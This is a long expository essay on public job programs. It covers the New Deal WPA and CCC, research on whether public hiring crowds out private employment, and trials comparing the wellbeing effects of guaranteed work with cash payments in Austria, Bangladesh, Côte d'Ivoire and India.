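In late 1934, about 5 million families and single people were on emergency relief, and about 3.5 million of these cases included someone who could work. Roosevelt and Congress decided to offer those people federal jobs and return responsibility for the rest to the states, with some federal help for the elderly, the blind and dependent children. In April 1935, Congress appropriated about $4.9 billion, or nearly 7 percent of that year's GDP. More than 40 agencies shared the money, but the WPA soon provided about three-quarters of the jobs.

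The WPA's planners did not try to employ everyone. *Works Progress Administration* reports that they started with 5.15 million unemployed people who were able to work and looking for it, then subtracted 1.6 million because they would hire only one person per family. That left about 3.5 million. Applicants had to be unemployed adults whom a local welfare agency had certified as in need. So many qualified in 1935 that the money ran short. GG Archives' *The WPA Under the Federal Works Agency* describes an October ruling that the WPA would take nobody certified after the end of that month until the next budget year. The WPA was therefore not a job guarantee, because people could meet every condition and still be turned away.

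Roosevelt wanted pay to be higher than relief but too low to tempt people away from private jobs. The resulting "security wage" was a fixed monthly sum that depended on skill, region and local population. It originally ranged from $19 for unskilled workers in the rural South to $94 for professionals in big northern cities. Unlike FERA pay, it did not vary with the family's shortfall, so a worker with six children earned the same as a neighbor with one.

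States, cities and counties proposed most of the projects and had to pay part of the cost. Federal officials checked whether enough people on relief lived nearby and whether non-labor costs would be too high. They also favored work that private firms did not normally do, to avoid competing with them.

The Works Program, which included the CCC, employed more than 3.8 million people in February 1936, according to the WPA's *The Works Program in Review* (1936). Over 3 million of them worked for the WPA. WPA employment peaked at 3.33 million in November 1938. The agency employed about 8.5 million people over its eight years, and nearly a quarter of American families depended on its wages at some point.

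The federal government spent $10.1 billion on WPA projects, or a little over 1 percent of GDP during those years. Local sponsors added $2.8 billion. In the budget year that ended in June 1939, when the WPA employed more than 3 million people on average, wages alone came to about 2 percent of GDP.

### What the workers built

WPA workers built or improved 651,000 miles of road and 125,110 buildings, and laid 16,100 miles of water mains. They also ran literacy classes and served school lunches. The construction totals include repairs, so a mile of patched country lane counts the same as a mile of new highway.

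Critics said much of the work was pointless. The insult "leaf-raking" came from projects that local governments ran before FERA, when they had labor but almost no money for materials. WPA officials admitted that hasty starts and a lack of plans caused "much of the confusion and waste" in the early federal programs too, though they thought efficiency improved later.

The WPA's rules also limited what its workers could produce. Suppose a town has $10,000 to spend on a road. A contractor with machines might spend $3,000 of it on wages and finish two miles, while a relief crew with shovels might spend $8,000 on wages and finish one. Using the relief crew gives more people an income, but each worker adds less to the road, which keeps *v*, the value of the work, low.

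Sponsors covered about 22 percent of the cost of WPA projects, which gives a rough idea of *v*. They presumably thought the work was worth at least that much, and may have valued it at far more, since they had no reason to offer more than the WPA required. But they often contributed equipment and materials instead of cash, and may have overstated what these were worth. Nobody measured what the public would have paid for the roads and lunches.

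### Effects on private employment

*The Dynamics of Relief Spending and the Private Urban Labor Market* (Neumann, Fishback and Kantor, 2010) estimates how relief affected private jobs, using monthly records from 44 cities for 1933 to 1939. It relates each month's private employment, earnings and relief spending to the same three measures over the previous nine months. It then traces what usually followed an unexpected rise in relief spending, controlling for lasting differences between cities and for events that affected every city at once.

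Before mid-1935, when general relief (which included FERA money) rose in a city, private employment fell for about six months and then rose above its usual level. Over three years, a city gained about one month of private work for every seven or eight months of relief it gave to a family. Recipients' spending could explain the gain, since shops and suppliers would have needed more staff.

After 1935, private employment fell when WPA spending rose. Each additional month of WPA work was associated with a loss of 0.66 months of private work in Cleveland, 0.92 in New York and 1.33 in Los Angeles. Private earnings rose slightly, which suggests that employers had to offer more to attract workers.

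Private workers in Ohio earned about $102 a month. If a month of WPA work in Cleveland displaced two-thirds of a month of private work, the city lost about $67 of private output, valued at the wages of the people who would have produced it. The WPA work would have had to be worth more than $67 plus the cost of materials to leave the country better off. Except under the CWA, there was no such loss before mid-1935.

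The WPA paid only about half as much per hour as private contractors paid on government projects, but Neumann and colleagues think that people valued the security of WPA work. Of the people on work relief in February 1936, 16 percent stayed on it without a break for the next three years. Leaving a WPA job for a private one was risky because the private job might end in a month. WPA officials investigated employers' complaints and found few workers who had refused private jobs at the usual wage. Workers could still have preferred WPA jobs, because people can search less hard for private work without turning down an offer.

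Unemployment was also lower after 1935, so private firms were more likely to want the same workers. But that cannot be the whole explanation, because private employment also fell after increases in CWA spending, when unemployment was near its peak. The CWA paid close to private wages, which may have made its jobs harder for employers to match.

The size of these effects is very uncertain. The data cover large cities in 13 states, none of them in the South, and the employment figures include only firms already being surveyed. Because the estimates exclude the effects of nationwide events, they miss any jobs that WPA wages created across the whole country. A separate test in the same study found that past WPA spending did not significantly help predict private employment. Some earlier studies found no effect on private jobs, while an unpublished one found a loss of about half a job for each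 relief job.

Other research on the New Deal also finds more evidence of higher incomes than of higher employment. *How Successful Was the New Deal?* (Fishback 2017) reviews studies that followed the same counties, cities or states over time. A dollar of relief or public works spending raised a state's income by about a dollar. The programs also reduced crime and deaths and drew people to places that received more money, but they generally did not raise private employment. *In Search of the Multiplier for Federal Spending in the States* (Fishback and Kachanovskaya) examines all federal spending, not just work relief, and finds that its effect on employment was negligible and may have been negative.

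### Were relief workers unemployed?

The standard unemployment figures for the 1930s include people on work relief. Michael Darby argued in *Three and a Half Million U.S. Employees Have Been Mislaid* (1976) that these people should count as employed because they worked for a government wage. Counting them this way lowers the 1938 unemployment rate from 19 percent to 12.5 percent and makes the recovery under Roosevelt look much faster.

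Jonathan Kesselman and N. E. Savin replied to Darby in *Three-and-a-Half Million Workers Never Were Lost* (1978). They argued that the government had created relief jobs only because ordinary jobs were missing, and that it required most applicants to show that they were poor. Counting relief jobs as ordinary employment would make the private economy look healthier than it was. If a government hired every unemployed person to dig ditches, Darby's method would show no unemployment, however few workers private firms wanted.

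Darby's count is the more accurate measure of how many people had no work or wage, while the standard count better shows how far private hiring had recovered. But the standard count assumes that relief workers would otherwise have been unemployed. If some would have found private jobs, as the estimates for Cleveland suggest, closing the WPA would have added fewer people to the unemployed than it released. Even by Darby's count, unemployment stayed above 9 percent in every year from 1931 to 1939.

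### What happened to the young men of the CCC

Most research on the programs follows places rather than people. *The Lifetime Impacts of the New Deal's Youth Employment Program* (Aizer, Early and colleagues, 2024) is an exception, tracing men from the CCC for the rest of their lives. The CCC sent poor, unmarried men, mostly aged 17 to 25, to rural camps where they planted forests and built parks. They earned $30 a month and had to send $25 of it home. The government also fed and housed them and gave them medical care, and later added compulsory classes. Each position cost about $1,000 a year. About 3 million men enrolled.

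The researchers had records for 23,722 men who served in Colorado and New Mexico in the program's last years. They matched these to the 1940 census, military records, Social Security files and death records. They had no suitable comparison group of men who never joined, so they compared men who stayed longer with men who left sooner.

An extra year in the Civilian Conservation Corps (CCC) was associated with 5.2 percent higher lifetime earnings, or about $50 a month averaged over a man's 35 highest-earning years. Men who served a year longer also lived about a year longer and were 10 percent less likely to claim disability benefits. In the 1940 census, however, men who had served longer were no more likely to be employed and had no higher wages. Anyone evaluating the CCC on that data alone would have judged it a failure as job training.

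The gain in survival did not appear until after age 55. Health and mobility may explain the delay. An extra year of service added about an inch to a man's height, probably because many recruits were underfed teenagers who were still growing. It also added about two months of schooling and made men more likely to move, often to counties with higher wages and lower death rates.

Men who stayed longer might have been healthier or more determined to begin with, but the records do not show a consistent pattern. Better-educated men tended to stay longer, but so did men from large, poor households. Comparing men who left only because their camp closed with men who completed a term gave a similar but very imprecise estimate for length of life. Aizer and colleagues also corrected for possible bias with data from a randomized trial of Job Corps, a modern program based on the CCC, and this hardly changed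 the results. The earnings result is less certain than the one for length of life because it varied more with the method and comes from about half the men, those whose Social Security records the researchers could find and use.

These gains would not have made up for growing up in the Depression. From research on a later recession, the same team estimated that the Depression cost young men 26 percent of their lifetime income. At 5.2 percent for each year of service, a man would have needed five years in the CCC to recover that, but the limit was two. Counting longer lives, the team still valued the program's benefits at 6 dollars for every dollar of net government spending. Without the longer lives the figure was 2.50 dollars, and with only the short-run effects it was less than 1 dollar. The team could not separate the effect of the work from that of the food and medical care.

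### Who was left out

The CCC did not accept women. A much smaller set of camps for women took about 8,500. The WPA did hire women, but its limit of one worker per family usually meant the job went to a husband. Women held fewer than one in five WPA jobs for most of the 1930s, though they made up about a quarter of the labor force. Many worked in sewing rooms at the lowest pay rates.

Roosevelt's orders banned racial discrimination in the WPA, and by 1939 about one in seven of its workers was Black, compared with one in ten Americans. But Black Americans were much more likely to be poor and unemployed. Local officials decided who was in need, and in parts of the South they removed Black workers from the rolls at harvest time so planters could hire them cheaply. Most CCC camps were segregated, and the CCC limited Black enrollment to about a tenth of the total.

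Pay rules could discriminate without mentioning race. The security wage was lowest in the rural South, where a large share of Black Americans lived. FERA paid "prevailing" local wages, which also reproduced any discrimination by private employers. A national minimum would have prevented some of this, but FERA dropped its minimum of 30 cents an hour in November 1934.

### Jobs and elections

Critics accused Roosevelt of creating jobs where they would win votes. Gavin Wright tested this in *The Political Economy of New Deal Spending* (1974). A president who wants to win the electoral college gains more from spending in small states whose voters often switch parties. In the 1930s, Nevada had one electoral vote for every 30,000 residents, while New York had one for every 268,000. If the same spending per person had the same effect on voters, a dollar would have about nine times the electoral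 effect in Nevada. Wright found that federal spending followed this pattern and that states with more swing voting had more WPA jobs per person.

John Wallis replied that economic conditions also affected the allocation. In a 1998 paper subtitled "With and without Nevada", he showed how much the results depended on that state. Nevada's small population made it politically valuable by Wright's measure, but it also had vast federal lands and long highways to maintain, so high spending per person there could have had little to do with elections. FERA also expected states to contribute their own money, which helped states that could afford to.

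The timing of spending offers another test. Neumann and colleagues found that relief rose after private employment fell, as it would if officials were responding to need. They also found that, after adjusting for local employment, earnings and past relief, WPA spending was higher in election years, especially from August to November, which fits the critics' charge. But their WPA data include only two election years, 1936 and 1938, and the second fell during or just after a severe national recession. Local employment figures may not capture everything that led Washington to spend more that year.

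The evidence of abuse was clearer within particular states. A Senate committee found that officials in Kentucky, Tennessee and Pennsylvania had pressed WPA workers for votes or campaign contributions during the 1938 primaries. Congress responded with the Hatch Act of 1939, which made it a crime to promise or withhold relief jobs in return for political support, or to ask relief workers for campaign money. The act also barred most federal executive-branch employees from taking an active part in campaigns. It could protect individual workers, but it did not stop the government from giving more jobs to one state than another.

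### The end of the programs

In 1937, when private business seemed to be recovering, the government cut the WPA to about 1.5 million workers. A new recession began that year, and by November 1938 the WPA had more than doubled. The temporary improvement in hiring had not permanently ended workers' need for public jobs.

Military production and the draft then absorbed almost all of the unemployed. WPA employment fell from an average of 2 million in the 1940 budget year to 271,000 in 1943, while the national unemployment rate fell from almost 15 percent to about 2 percent. Some WPA workers had trained for defense jobs, but employers were so short of labor that they would have hired many of them without the training. In December 1942, Roosevelt ordered the WPA to close, saying that a national work relief program was "no longer necessary".

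The programs ended without the layoffs that followed job guarantees in China and East Germany. The fall in demand for labor that they dealt with lasted about a decade, so nobody learned whether taxpayers would have supported the programs for longer or whether towns would have run out of useful projects. Even in 1942, Roosevelt acknowledged that some groups of workers were still on the rolls and might need help, but the federal government left them to the states and localities.

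## Do public jobs displace private work?

In Cleveland after 1935, each month of WPA work was associated with the loss of about two-thirds of a month of private work. Economists call such a loss crowding out. For ordinary public employees such as clerks, teachers and nurses, their estimates range from a loss of 150 private jobs to a gain of 130 for every 100 public jobs.

If a public job costs the government $40,000 a year and displaces half a private job, each job added to the economy costs $80,000 a year. If each public job displaces a whole private job, total employment does not rise, though the country still gains if the public work is worth more than the work it replaced.

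### How public hiring affects private firms

Suppose a ministry opens an office with 100 posts in a medium-sized town. Some of the new staff come from private firms. As in the Gulf, people may hold out for a ministry post, and students may choose courses that suit the civil service. Other firms have to raise pay, and they may lose the engineers and managers who are hardest to replace. If the government raises taxes to pay the salaries, households have less to spend. A new public clinic or bus service can also take customers from private ones.

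The new staff also spend their salaries, so restaurants, builders and hairdressers in the town hire more people. A factory that sells to the whole country gains almost nothing from this spending, but it has to pay higher local wages and rents. We therefore expect the town to lose factory jobs and gain service jobs, and the total could rise or fall.

### Estimates per 100 public jobs

| Place and period | All private jobs | Manufacturing or industry | Other private jobs |
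|---|---|---|---|
| 17 OECD countries, 1960–2000 | −150 | No estimate | No estimate |
| Up to 139 rich and poor countries, 1988–2011 | About −100 | No estimate | No estimate |
| English districts, 2003–07 | Close to 0 | −44 | +52 |
| English districts, 1999–2007 | −100 | −78 | −22 |
| Bonn, by 1987 | +86 | −19 | +105 |
| Spanish cities, 1980–2001 | +130 | No estimate | Most of the gain |

*Public employment and labor market performances* (Algan, Cahuc and Zylberberg, 2002) gives the largest estimate of private job losses. It studied members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and estimated that 100 new public jobs eliminated about 150 private jobs and added about 33 people to the unemployed, which implies that another 17 stopped looking for work. Public jobs displaced more private work where public employees did work that private firms could also do, and where public jobs offered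 much better pay or benefits.

Behar and Mok (2013), in *Does Public-Sector Employment Fully Crowd Out Private-Sector Employment?*, included many developing countries. They tracked changes within each country and adjusted for economic growth, urbanization, trade and employment law. Their main estimates range from 80 to 127 private jobs lost for every 100 public jobs, including one estimate of 98. Unemployment barely changed in most of their estimates. The 2019 version of the paper adds that crowding out may be somewhat weaker in developing countries.

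Governments may hire more people because private jobs are disappearing, which would make public hiring look more harmful than it is. Behar and Mok tried to correct for this by using earlier levels of public employment to predict later ones, but a long decline in private hiring could affect both.

They also measure public and private jobs as shares of the labor force, which can exaggerate the loss. Suppose a labor force of 1,000 has 200 people in public jobs, 700 in private jobs and 100 unemployed. The government then hires 100 women who had not been looking for work. No private firm loses a worker, but the labor force grows to 1,100, so the private share falls from 70 to 63.6 percent while the public share rises from 20 to 27.3 percent. Those changes would look like a loss of about 88 private jobs from creating 100 public ones. The error could be large for the Gulf states, where public jobs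 have been especially important for women.

### Evidence from cities and districts

Comparing places within one country avoids some of these problems, since they share most of the same laws and taxes. In *The effect of public sector employment on local labour markets*, Faggio and Overman (2014) studied 352 English districts. The government might send jobs to places where factories were closing, which could bias a comparison based on actual hiring. They therefore predicted each district's new public jobs from its initial public share of employment and the national growth rate of public employment. If public employment grew by 4 percent nationally, the predicted gain in public jobs would equal 1.2 percent of total employment in a district where 30 percent of jobs were public, and 0.4 percent in a district where 10 percent were.

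Faggio and Overman found no clear effect on total private employment between 2003 and 2007, but the plausible range ran from a loss of 58 jobs to a gain of 74. Their estimate for the longer period was a loss of 100, perhaps because wages and rents took several years to affect employers. But the difference could also be due to chance, and the older data misclassified some private schools and clinics as public.

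West Germany made Bonn, a modest university city, its seat of government in 1949 for reasons unrelated to the local economy. In *The impact of public employment*, Becker, Heblich and Sturm (2021) compared Bonn with a weighted average of eight cities that had developed similarly before 1949. By 1987, Bonn had gained about 15,600 more public jobs than this average and about 13,400 more private ones. The number of extra private jobs per 100 extra public jobs rose from 49 around 1960 to 66 by 1970 and 86 by 1987.

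Becker and colleagues consider this an upper bound, because a national government attracts lobbyists, diplomats and visitors that a tax office does not. They found no sign that private firms in Bonn became more productive. Instead, better theaters, hospitals and other amenities seem to have drawn people to the city. The loss of industrial jobs was too small to distinguish from chance.

Differences in housing may help explain why the results got better over time in Bonn and worse in England. Where builders can add homes easily, newcomers can fill both public posts and jobs in shops. Faggio and Overman suspect that England's strict planning rules, or its benefit system, kept the local workforce from growing. In *Life after public employment retrenchment*, Auricchio, Ciani and colleagues (2020) found that private employment grew in response to Italy's public job cuts between 2001 and 2011, also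 partly because of housing costs. Most of the growth was in firms that sell outside their own area.

Local gains can disappear at the national level. When people moved to Bonn, other cities lost workers and customers, and taxpayers across West Germany paid the public salaries there. In *Local labor market effects of public employment*, Jofre Monseny, Silva Becerra and Vázquez Grenno (2016) studied Spanish cities and found the largest gain in private jobs of all the local studies. But they calculated that raising a city's public employment by half would lower its unemployment rate only from 15.6 to 15.0 percent, because people would move there for the jobs. The local studies therefore probably understate how much public hiring displaces private work nationally, while the cross-country studies may overstate it.

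### Waiting for a public job

How could 100 public jobs cost 150 private ones? Faggio and Overman describe a simple model in which workers can either take a private job or compete for a public one. Suppose private jobs pay 1,000 dollars a month, public jobs pay 1,500, and people earn nothing if they fail to get a public post. Workers will keep joining the competition until only two in three succeed, because two-thirds of 1,500 is 1,000. If the government adds 100 posts, 150 people leave private work to compete for them, and 50 end up unemployed. As long as private pay stays the same,

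$$\frac{\text{private jobs lost}}{\text{public jobs added}} = \frac{\text{public wage}}{\text{private wage}}$$

The match with the OECD estimate depends on the wages chosen here, so it does not show that waiting caused the loss. Fewer people would compete for public jobs if private wages rose as workers left, and more would compete if parents supported those who failed to get one.

By the same arithmetic, cutting 100 posts should send 150 people back to private work. The Indian state of Tamil Nadu made such a cut in November 2001, when a budget crisis led it to freeze most hiring for administrative posts. Doctors, police and teachers were exempt. Advertised vacancies in the affected posts fell by 86 percent, from about 2,100 a year to 300, and stayed low until the state lifted the freeze in July 2006.

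Mangal (2022), in *The Long-Run Costs of Highly Competitive Exams for Government Jobs*, found that graduates kept seeking government posts during the hiring freeze instead of taking private jobs. The posts still advertised attracted about as many applicants as before, despite far fewer vacancies. Employment among men due to graduate during the freeze fell by 9 percentage points, from a base of 73 percent, relative to older graduates and men in other states. Some of these men were unemployed, and others enrolled in further study, as is common while preparing for the exams.

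The missing posts would have employed at most 0.6 percent of these men, so the loss of those jobs explains little of the fall. Employment barely changed among men with too little schooling to apply, which makes a general slump a less likely cause. Wages in the state also rose by about 8 percent, as we would expect if fewer people were available for work.

Nobody knew how long the freeze would last, so a candidate who stopped studying risked falling behind when hiring resumed. With fewer exams, candidates also had fewer chances to learn that they were unlikely to pass. The freeze did not make a government job less valuable to the person who got one.

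A decade later, the most affected men were more likely to have no occupation, though there was no effect on answers to a more direct question about current employment. They were also less likely to be married and more likely to live with their parents or grandparents, and their older relatives were retiring later. The men's households seemed to spend about 12 percent less per earner, though that estimate is imprecise. Mangal's data do not record how many hours anyone studied, so the link to exam preparation is an inference.

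Behar and Mok conclude that private jobs would almost completely replace any public jobs that a government cut. Tamil Nadu's experience suggests that this may take many years if the government hires fewer people but keeps the pay and security of public jobs as attractive as before. In 2025, nearly 1.56 million people in India still applied for 32,438 junior railway posts, about 48 for each one, according to Business Today's *Why government jobs are disappearing even as millions of Indians chase them* (2026).

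### Norway

The Gulf states combine large public payrolls with low productivity, but the two need not go together. Norway is also a major oil exporter, and Becker and colleagues report that nearly 30 percent of its workers had public jobs in 2005, about twice the OECD average. Yet Norwegian workers produce more per hour than workers in most rich countries, and the economy outside oil and gas is also highly productive.

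One difference between Norway and Kuwait is pay. In Norway, unions and employers in export manufacturing usually negotiate first, and the raises they agree on guide those in the rest of the economy, including the public sector. Norwegian graduates often earn less in government than in private firms, so they have much less reason than Kuwaitis to wait for a public post.

Norway also limits how much oil money the government can spend. The state puts its oil revenue into a fund that invests abroad, and under a 2001 guideline it should on average spend no more than the fund's expected return after inflation, now set at 3 percent a year. Suppose an oil boom brings in 100 billion dollars and a public post costs 75,000 a year. Spending the money at once would pay for 1.3 million posts for one year, while the guideline would allow 40,000 posts indefinitely. Taxes still cover most public spending,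 so voters pay much of the cost of extra staff. Investing abroad also keeps oil money from driving up wages and prices at home, which would hurt other exporters.

Norway's public employees also do different work, many of them in kindergartens, schools, hospitals and elder care. If one kindergarten worker looks after four children and two of their parents can then take private jobs, the public post has added two people to the private workforce. An extra clerk in an overstaffed ministry has no comparable effect.

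These differences do not prove which policy made Norway productive. It already had an educated population, a capable government and established industries when it discovered oil in the late 1960s. Public hiring may also have crowded out private jobs, even though Norway's firms are productive. Behar and Mok cite a study that found full crowding out in Sweden, which has a similarly large public sector but not the oil.

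### When displacement is small

Public hiring displaces less private work when public pay is close to what the same person could earn in a private firm. The right level of public pay varies by place, as Italy's uniform pay showed. IZA World of Labor, which summarizes research for policymakers, warns that public wages can raise unemployment if they are the same in every region or do not fall in a slump. But they are hard to adjust where unions negotiate national pay scales.

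Public jobs also displace less private work when they provide something that private firms need but would not provide themselves. A road inspector takes few customers from private firms, while a state-owned hotel competes with them directly. In places with a housing shortage, even useful public jobs can drive up rents and make it harder for factories to find workers.

Displacement is also smaller when many people cannot find work. In *Labor Rationing*, Breza, Kaur and Shamdasani studied Indian labor markets where about a quarter of the workforce received month-long outside jobs. In slack months, total employment and wages did not change, because other people took the work those workers would have done. In busy months, wages rose and local employment fell.

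Mangal recommends holding government hiring exams regularly and promptly, so that candidates do not spend years waiting for the next one. Limiting attempts could also shorten the wait, but it would not make a government job less attractive to candidates who still had attempts left.

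## Is a public job better for people than the same money in cash?

A public job can cost a government more than an equally helpful cash payment, and it may displace private work. It could still be the better choice if people gain something from working that money can't buy. Social scientists have studied this possibility since the early 1930s, when researchers from Vienna went to Marienthal, an Austrian village where the closure of a textile factory had left most residents out of work.

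### What Marienthal lost

The team spent six months on its field research. Migrant Knowledge (2020) reports that the team kept records on 478 families, collected time sheets from 80 people and noted what 40 families ate. The villagers suddenly had unlimited free time, but many did less with their time than before. For example, they borrowed about half as many books from the village library.

The results appeared in 1933 in a book by Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel, called *Marienthal* in its American edition. In a foreword to that edition, Lazarsfeld summed up a main thesis, that long unemployment makes people so apathetic they stop using even the few opportunities they still have. Lazarsfeld thought idleness caused much of the harm. Austria paid its unemployed a dole and left them with nothing to do, whereas Americans on the WPA at least had tasks to do.

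But the villagers had also lost their wages. The families who coped best had about 34 schillings a month per adult, while the most apathetic had about 19, so poverty could explain much of the difference between them. The study did not include a similar village with a working factory, and Lazarsfeld later admitted that its sampling had probably never been very good.

Marie Jahoda turned the findings into a theory of what people get from a job besides pay. A job structures the day and brings people into contact with others outside the family. It involves them in a shared purpose, gives them a recognized place in society and makes them active. Jahoda thought that everyone needs these five things and that hobbies or volunteering rarely supply enough of them.

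*Employment status, psychological needs, and mental health* (Paul, Scholl and colleagues, 2023) combined the results of many studies of the theory. Employed people reported more of all five benefits than unemployed people did. Together with income, the five accounted for 19 percent of the variation in mental health. These are correlations, though, and depressed people may find it harder both to keep a job and to structure their day.

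Retired people don't fit the theory well. Paul and colleagues found that they lacked the five benefits almost as much as unemployed people did. Yet *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice*, a 2026 review by Chan, Bales and colleagues at Google DeepMind, reports that more than 90 percent of American retirees say they are satisfied with their lives. Retirees who felt forced to stop working do worse than those who chose to. Unemployed people can also become happier when they reach retirement age, even if their income and daily routine stay the same. People don't expect pensioners to have jobs, so part of the harm of unemployment seems to come from shame and from having no choice.

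### Work or cash in a refugee camp

To separate the value of work from the value of pay, researchers have to give some people a job and others the same money without one. Hussam, Kelley and colleagues did this with 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh (*The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, 2022). The refugees, who had fled Myanmar, were 18 to 45 years old, could not legally take formal jobs, and had not worked in the previous two weeks.

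The researchers randomly assigned 149 blocks of the camps to three groups for eight weeks. In 83 blocks, they offered participants work at 150 taka a day, for an average of three days a week. The workers walked around their block four times a day and marked on picture sheets what their neighbors were doing, which took about two and a half hours a day. In another 33 blocks, participants received 450 taka a week (about $5.30), as much as the workers earned, for answering a five-minute survey. In the last 33 blocks, participants received only 50 taka for the survey.

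Everyone who was offered the job accepted it. Compared with the group that received 50 taka, the workers were 10 percentage points less likely to be depressed and scored 0.21 units higher on an index that combined depression, stress, life satisfaction and similar measures. The cash group scored only 0.06 units higher on the index than the 50-taka group, a difference that could have been due to chance. The workers also reported fewer days of illness and did better on tests of memory and arithmetic, where good results are hard to fake to please an interviewer.

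After the eight weeks, the researchers offered the workers one more week and asked how little they would accept for it. About 70 percent were willing to work for nothing. More than half still chose unpaid work over earning 200 taka for answering a short survey.

These workers had a reservation wage below zero. If someone would give up 200 taka to do a week's work, *r* is −200, and the job is worth providing even if it produces nothing, as long as organizing it costs less than 200 taka.

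A work program costs more than a cash program that pays people the same amount, because it also needs supervisors and materials. If these added 50 percent to the wage bill, the government could have paid the cash group 675 taka a week instead of 450 for the same total cost. Even if the benefit of cash grew in proportion to the payment, 675 taka would raise the index by 0.09 units, less than half the effect of work. Matching the job would take three and a half times the original 450 taka, though the estimated effect of cash is too imprecise for this ratio to be reliable.

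It is less clear why the work helped. Some workers received a calendar of their workdays in advance, but the extra structure made no difference. Employment did not noticeably change how people spent the rest of their time, and most already talked to many neighbors. The clearest change was that workers thought they mattered more to their families. This was mostly true of men, who ranked themselves lower within the family if they received only cash. Women felt more valuable to their families with either cash or work.

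Hussam and colleagues call the trial a proof of concept and warn against applying its results to other places or kinds of work. The refugees had very little else to do, and the job took only seven or eight hours a week. Someone who would happily work those hours for nothing might want good pay for the fortieth hour of a full-time week. The employer was also lenient, and no one risked dismissal.

### Guaranteed jobs in Marienthal

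In October 2020, Austria's public employment service returned to Marienthal, now part of the municipality of Gramatneusiedl, and offered a job to every resident who had been out of work for at least nine months. Participants first trained for about eight weeks. Some then found jobs with private employers, and the service subsidized their wage costs for a year. The rest joined a new social enterprise, where they repaired furniture, sewed or looked after public gardens. They earned at least the minimum wage for their occupation, about 1,500 euros a month. They could refuse a job without losing their benefits, but nobody who was offered one did.

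Kasy and Lehner (2025) evaluated the program in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*. They sorted the first 62 participants into similar pairs and randomly chose one person in each pair to start four months before the other. In February 2021, when only the early starters had jobs, their average income was about 1,280 euros a month, compared with 888 euros for those still waiting.

The first group also scored 0.68, compared with 0.57 for the second, on a 0-to-1 scale that measures the benefits on Jahoda's list and financial strain. The clearest gains were greater social recognition and fewer money worries. Anxiety and depression were slightly lower, but only about 40 people answered the survey, so those differences could easily have been chance. A year later, participants still scored higher on Jahoda's benefits than similar unemployed people in nearby towns.

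The evaluation did not include a group that received the same money without a job. Participants had almost 400 euros a month more than the people still waiting, and part of the scale measures financial strain, so some of the improvement must have come from the money. Kasy and Lehner doubt that the money explains all of it, because studies of cash payments usually find much smaller effects on wellbeing. The refugee trial supports their view, but its participants were very different.

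The cost figures are more encouraging. Until the end of 2022, the authorities spent 388 euros a month more on each participant than on comparable people in the other towns, and the participants' incomes rose by 390. Handing out the 388 euros in cash would have raised incomes by about the same amount, so any gain in recognition or purpose came at no extra cost to the budget. Over the whole program, which ended in March 2024, the authorities spent an average of only 242 euros a month more on each participant, because spending fell as more participants found ordinary jobs.

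The program was cheap partly because most of these people would otherwise have been living on benefits. Over three and a half years, similar people in the comparison towns were employed for an average of 216 days, compared with 771 for participants. A government that offered the same jobs to people with better prospects would save less on benefits, and the participants would give up more pay from private jobs.

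Long-term unemployment in the area almost disappeared, and short-term unemployment did not clearly rise, as it might have if the program had displaced other workers. But total unemployment did not fall unusually far compared with other towns. The local figures covered a wider postal area, where only about half of the long-term unemployed could join the program, so a small amount of displacement might not show up in them.

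### What participants give up

Public works programs in poorer countries often attract people who already have some work. In Côte d'Ivoire, the government hired young people in towns and cities to maintain roads for seven months at the formal minimum wage. More people applied than it could hire, so it chose by lottery. *Do Workfare Programs Live Up to Their Promises?* (Bertrand, Crépon and colleagues, 2021) compared the applicants who won the lottery with those who lost.

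The winners were only slightly more likely to have work during the program, because most of the losers found other work. But the winners earned more, and many moved from informal work into a regular wage job. More than a year after the program, they still had more savings, but the program had done little for their employment. Even with better-chosen participants, it would have raised earnings by less than it cost.

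The winners' wellbeing also improved while they had the jobs. But as Hussam and colleagues point out, this kind of trial cannot separate the effect of the work from the effect of the higher income. The lottery losers also got some of the benefits of working, because they found other jobs. A public job adds much less for someone who would otherwise have other work, such as selling phone cards, than for someone who would otherwise be sitting idle in a tent.

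Forgone earnings also help explain why India's rural job scheme did less for the poor in Bihar than an equal payment to everyone would have. Murgai and colleagues found that paying every household with a ration card for the poor would also have done more than the scheme. Many people in Bihar who wanted a job under the scheme could not get one. Murgai and colleagues thought the scheme could compete with cash if it hired these people, paid the full official wage and built things useful to the poor, though it would also cost more.

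The comparison measured only income. If the scheme's work had improved people's lives as much as the work in the refugee camp did, it might have been worth the lost income. But the scheme offered hard manual labor, often digging and carrying earth, while the refugees had a light clerical task.

### India's job guarantee and market wages

The scheme in Bihar was part of a national program that India created by law in 2005. Every rural household could claim up to 100 days of unskilled work a year at a set wage. If the local authorities did not provide work within 15 days of a request, they owed the applicant an unemployment allowance. In practice, local authorities often rationed the jobs, as they did in Bihar.

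The program could also help people who never worked for it. Suppose a landowner pays ten laborers 100 rupees a day each, and an eleventh could produce 130 rupees' worth of crops a day. To attract the eleventh, the landowner would have to offer 110 rupees and pay everyone else the same. The daily wage bill would rise from 1,000 to 1,210 rupees, so the extra worker would cost 210 rupees and wouldn't be worth hiring. If laborers can earn 110 rupees on public works, the landowner has to pay 110 anyway. The eleventh worker then adds only 110 rupees to the bill, less than the value of the extra crops, so the landowner gains by hiring them. Wages and private employment both rise, and the landowner makes less money than before the program.

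A large experiment in the state of Andhra Pradesh found something like this. The state was introducing biometric cards that made it harder for officials to steal or delay the scheme's wages. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2023) had the state introduce the cards earlier in some subdistricts, chosen at random, than in others. *General Equilibrium Effects of (Improving) Public Employment Programs* covers 157 subdistricts with about 60,000 people each.

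In the subdistricts that got the cards early, the earnings of households registered for the scheme rose 14 percent and poverty fell 26 percent. About 86 percent of the income gain came from outside the scheme, mainly through higher private wages and more private work. The lowest pay laborers would accept also rose, and employment grew more where a few people owned most of the land. This is what we would expect if landowners had been using their power to hold wages down.

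The result weakens the case for cash in Bihar, because Murgai and colleagues did not count gains of this kind. But it does not show that a job guarantee is better than cash, because the experiment compared a well-run job scheme with a badly run one. Bihar's scheme was badly run. Cash can raise wages too, since laborers with some money can turn down poor offers and spend more in local shops. A job guarantee has the advantage of offering workers a specific wage that private employers have to match.

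In December 2025, India's parliament replaced the 2005 law with the Viksit Bharat Guarantee for Rozgar and Ajeevika Mission (Gramin) Act. The new law promises rural households 125 days of work a year instead of 100, but it shifts more of the cost to the states. The central government used to cover all the wages for unskilled work. Most states must now pay 40 percent of the program's costs up to a spending limit that the central government sets for each state, and all of the costs above it. For another 1,000 rupees' worth of work, such a state pays 400 rupees if it is under its limit and the full 1,000 if it is over. This gives poor states with many applicants the most reason to turn people away.

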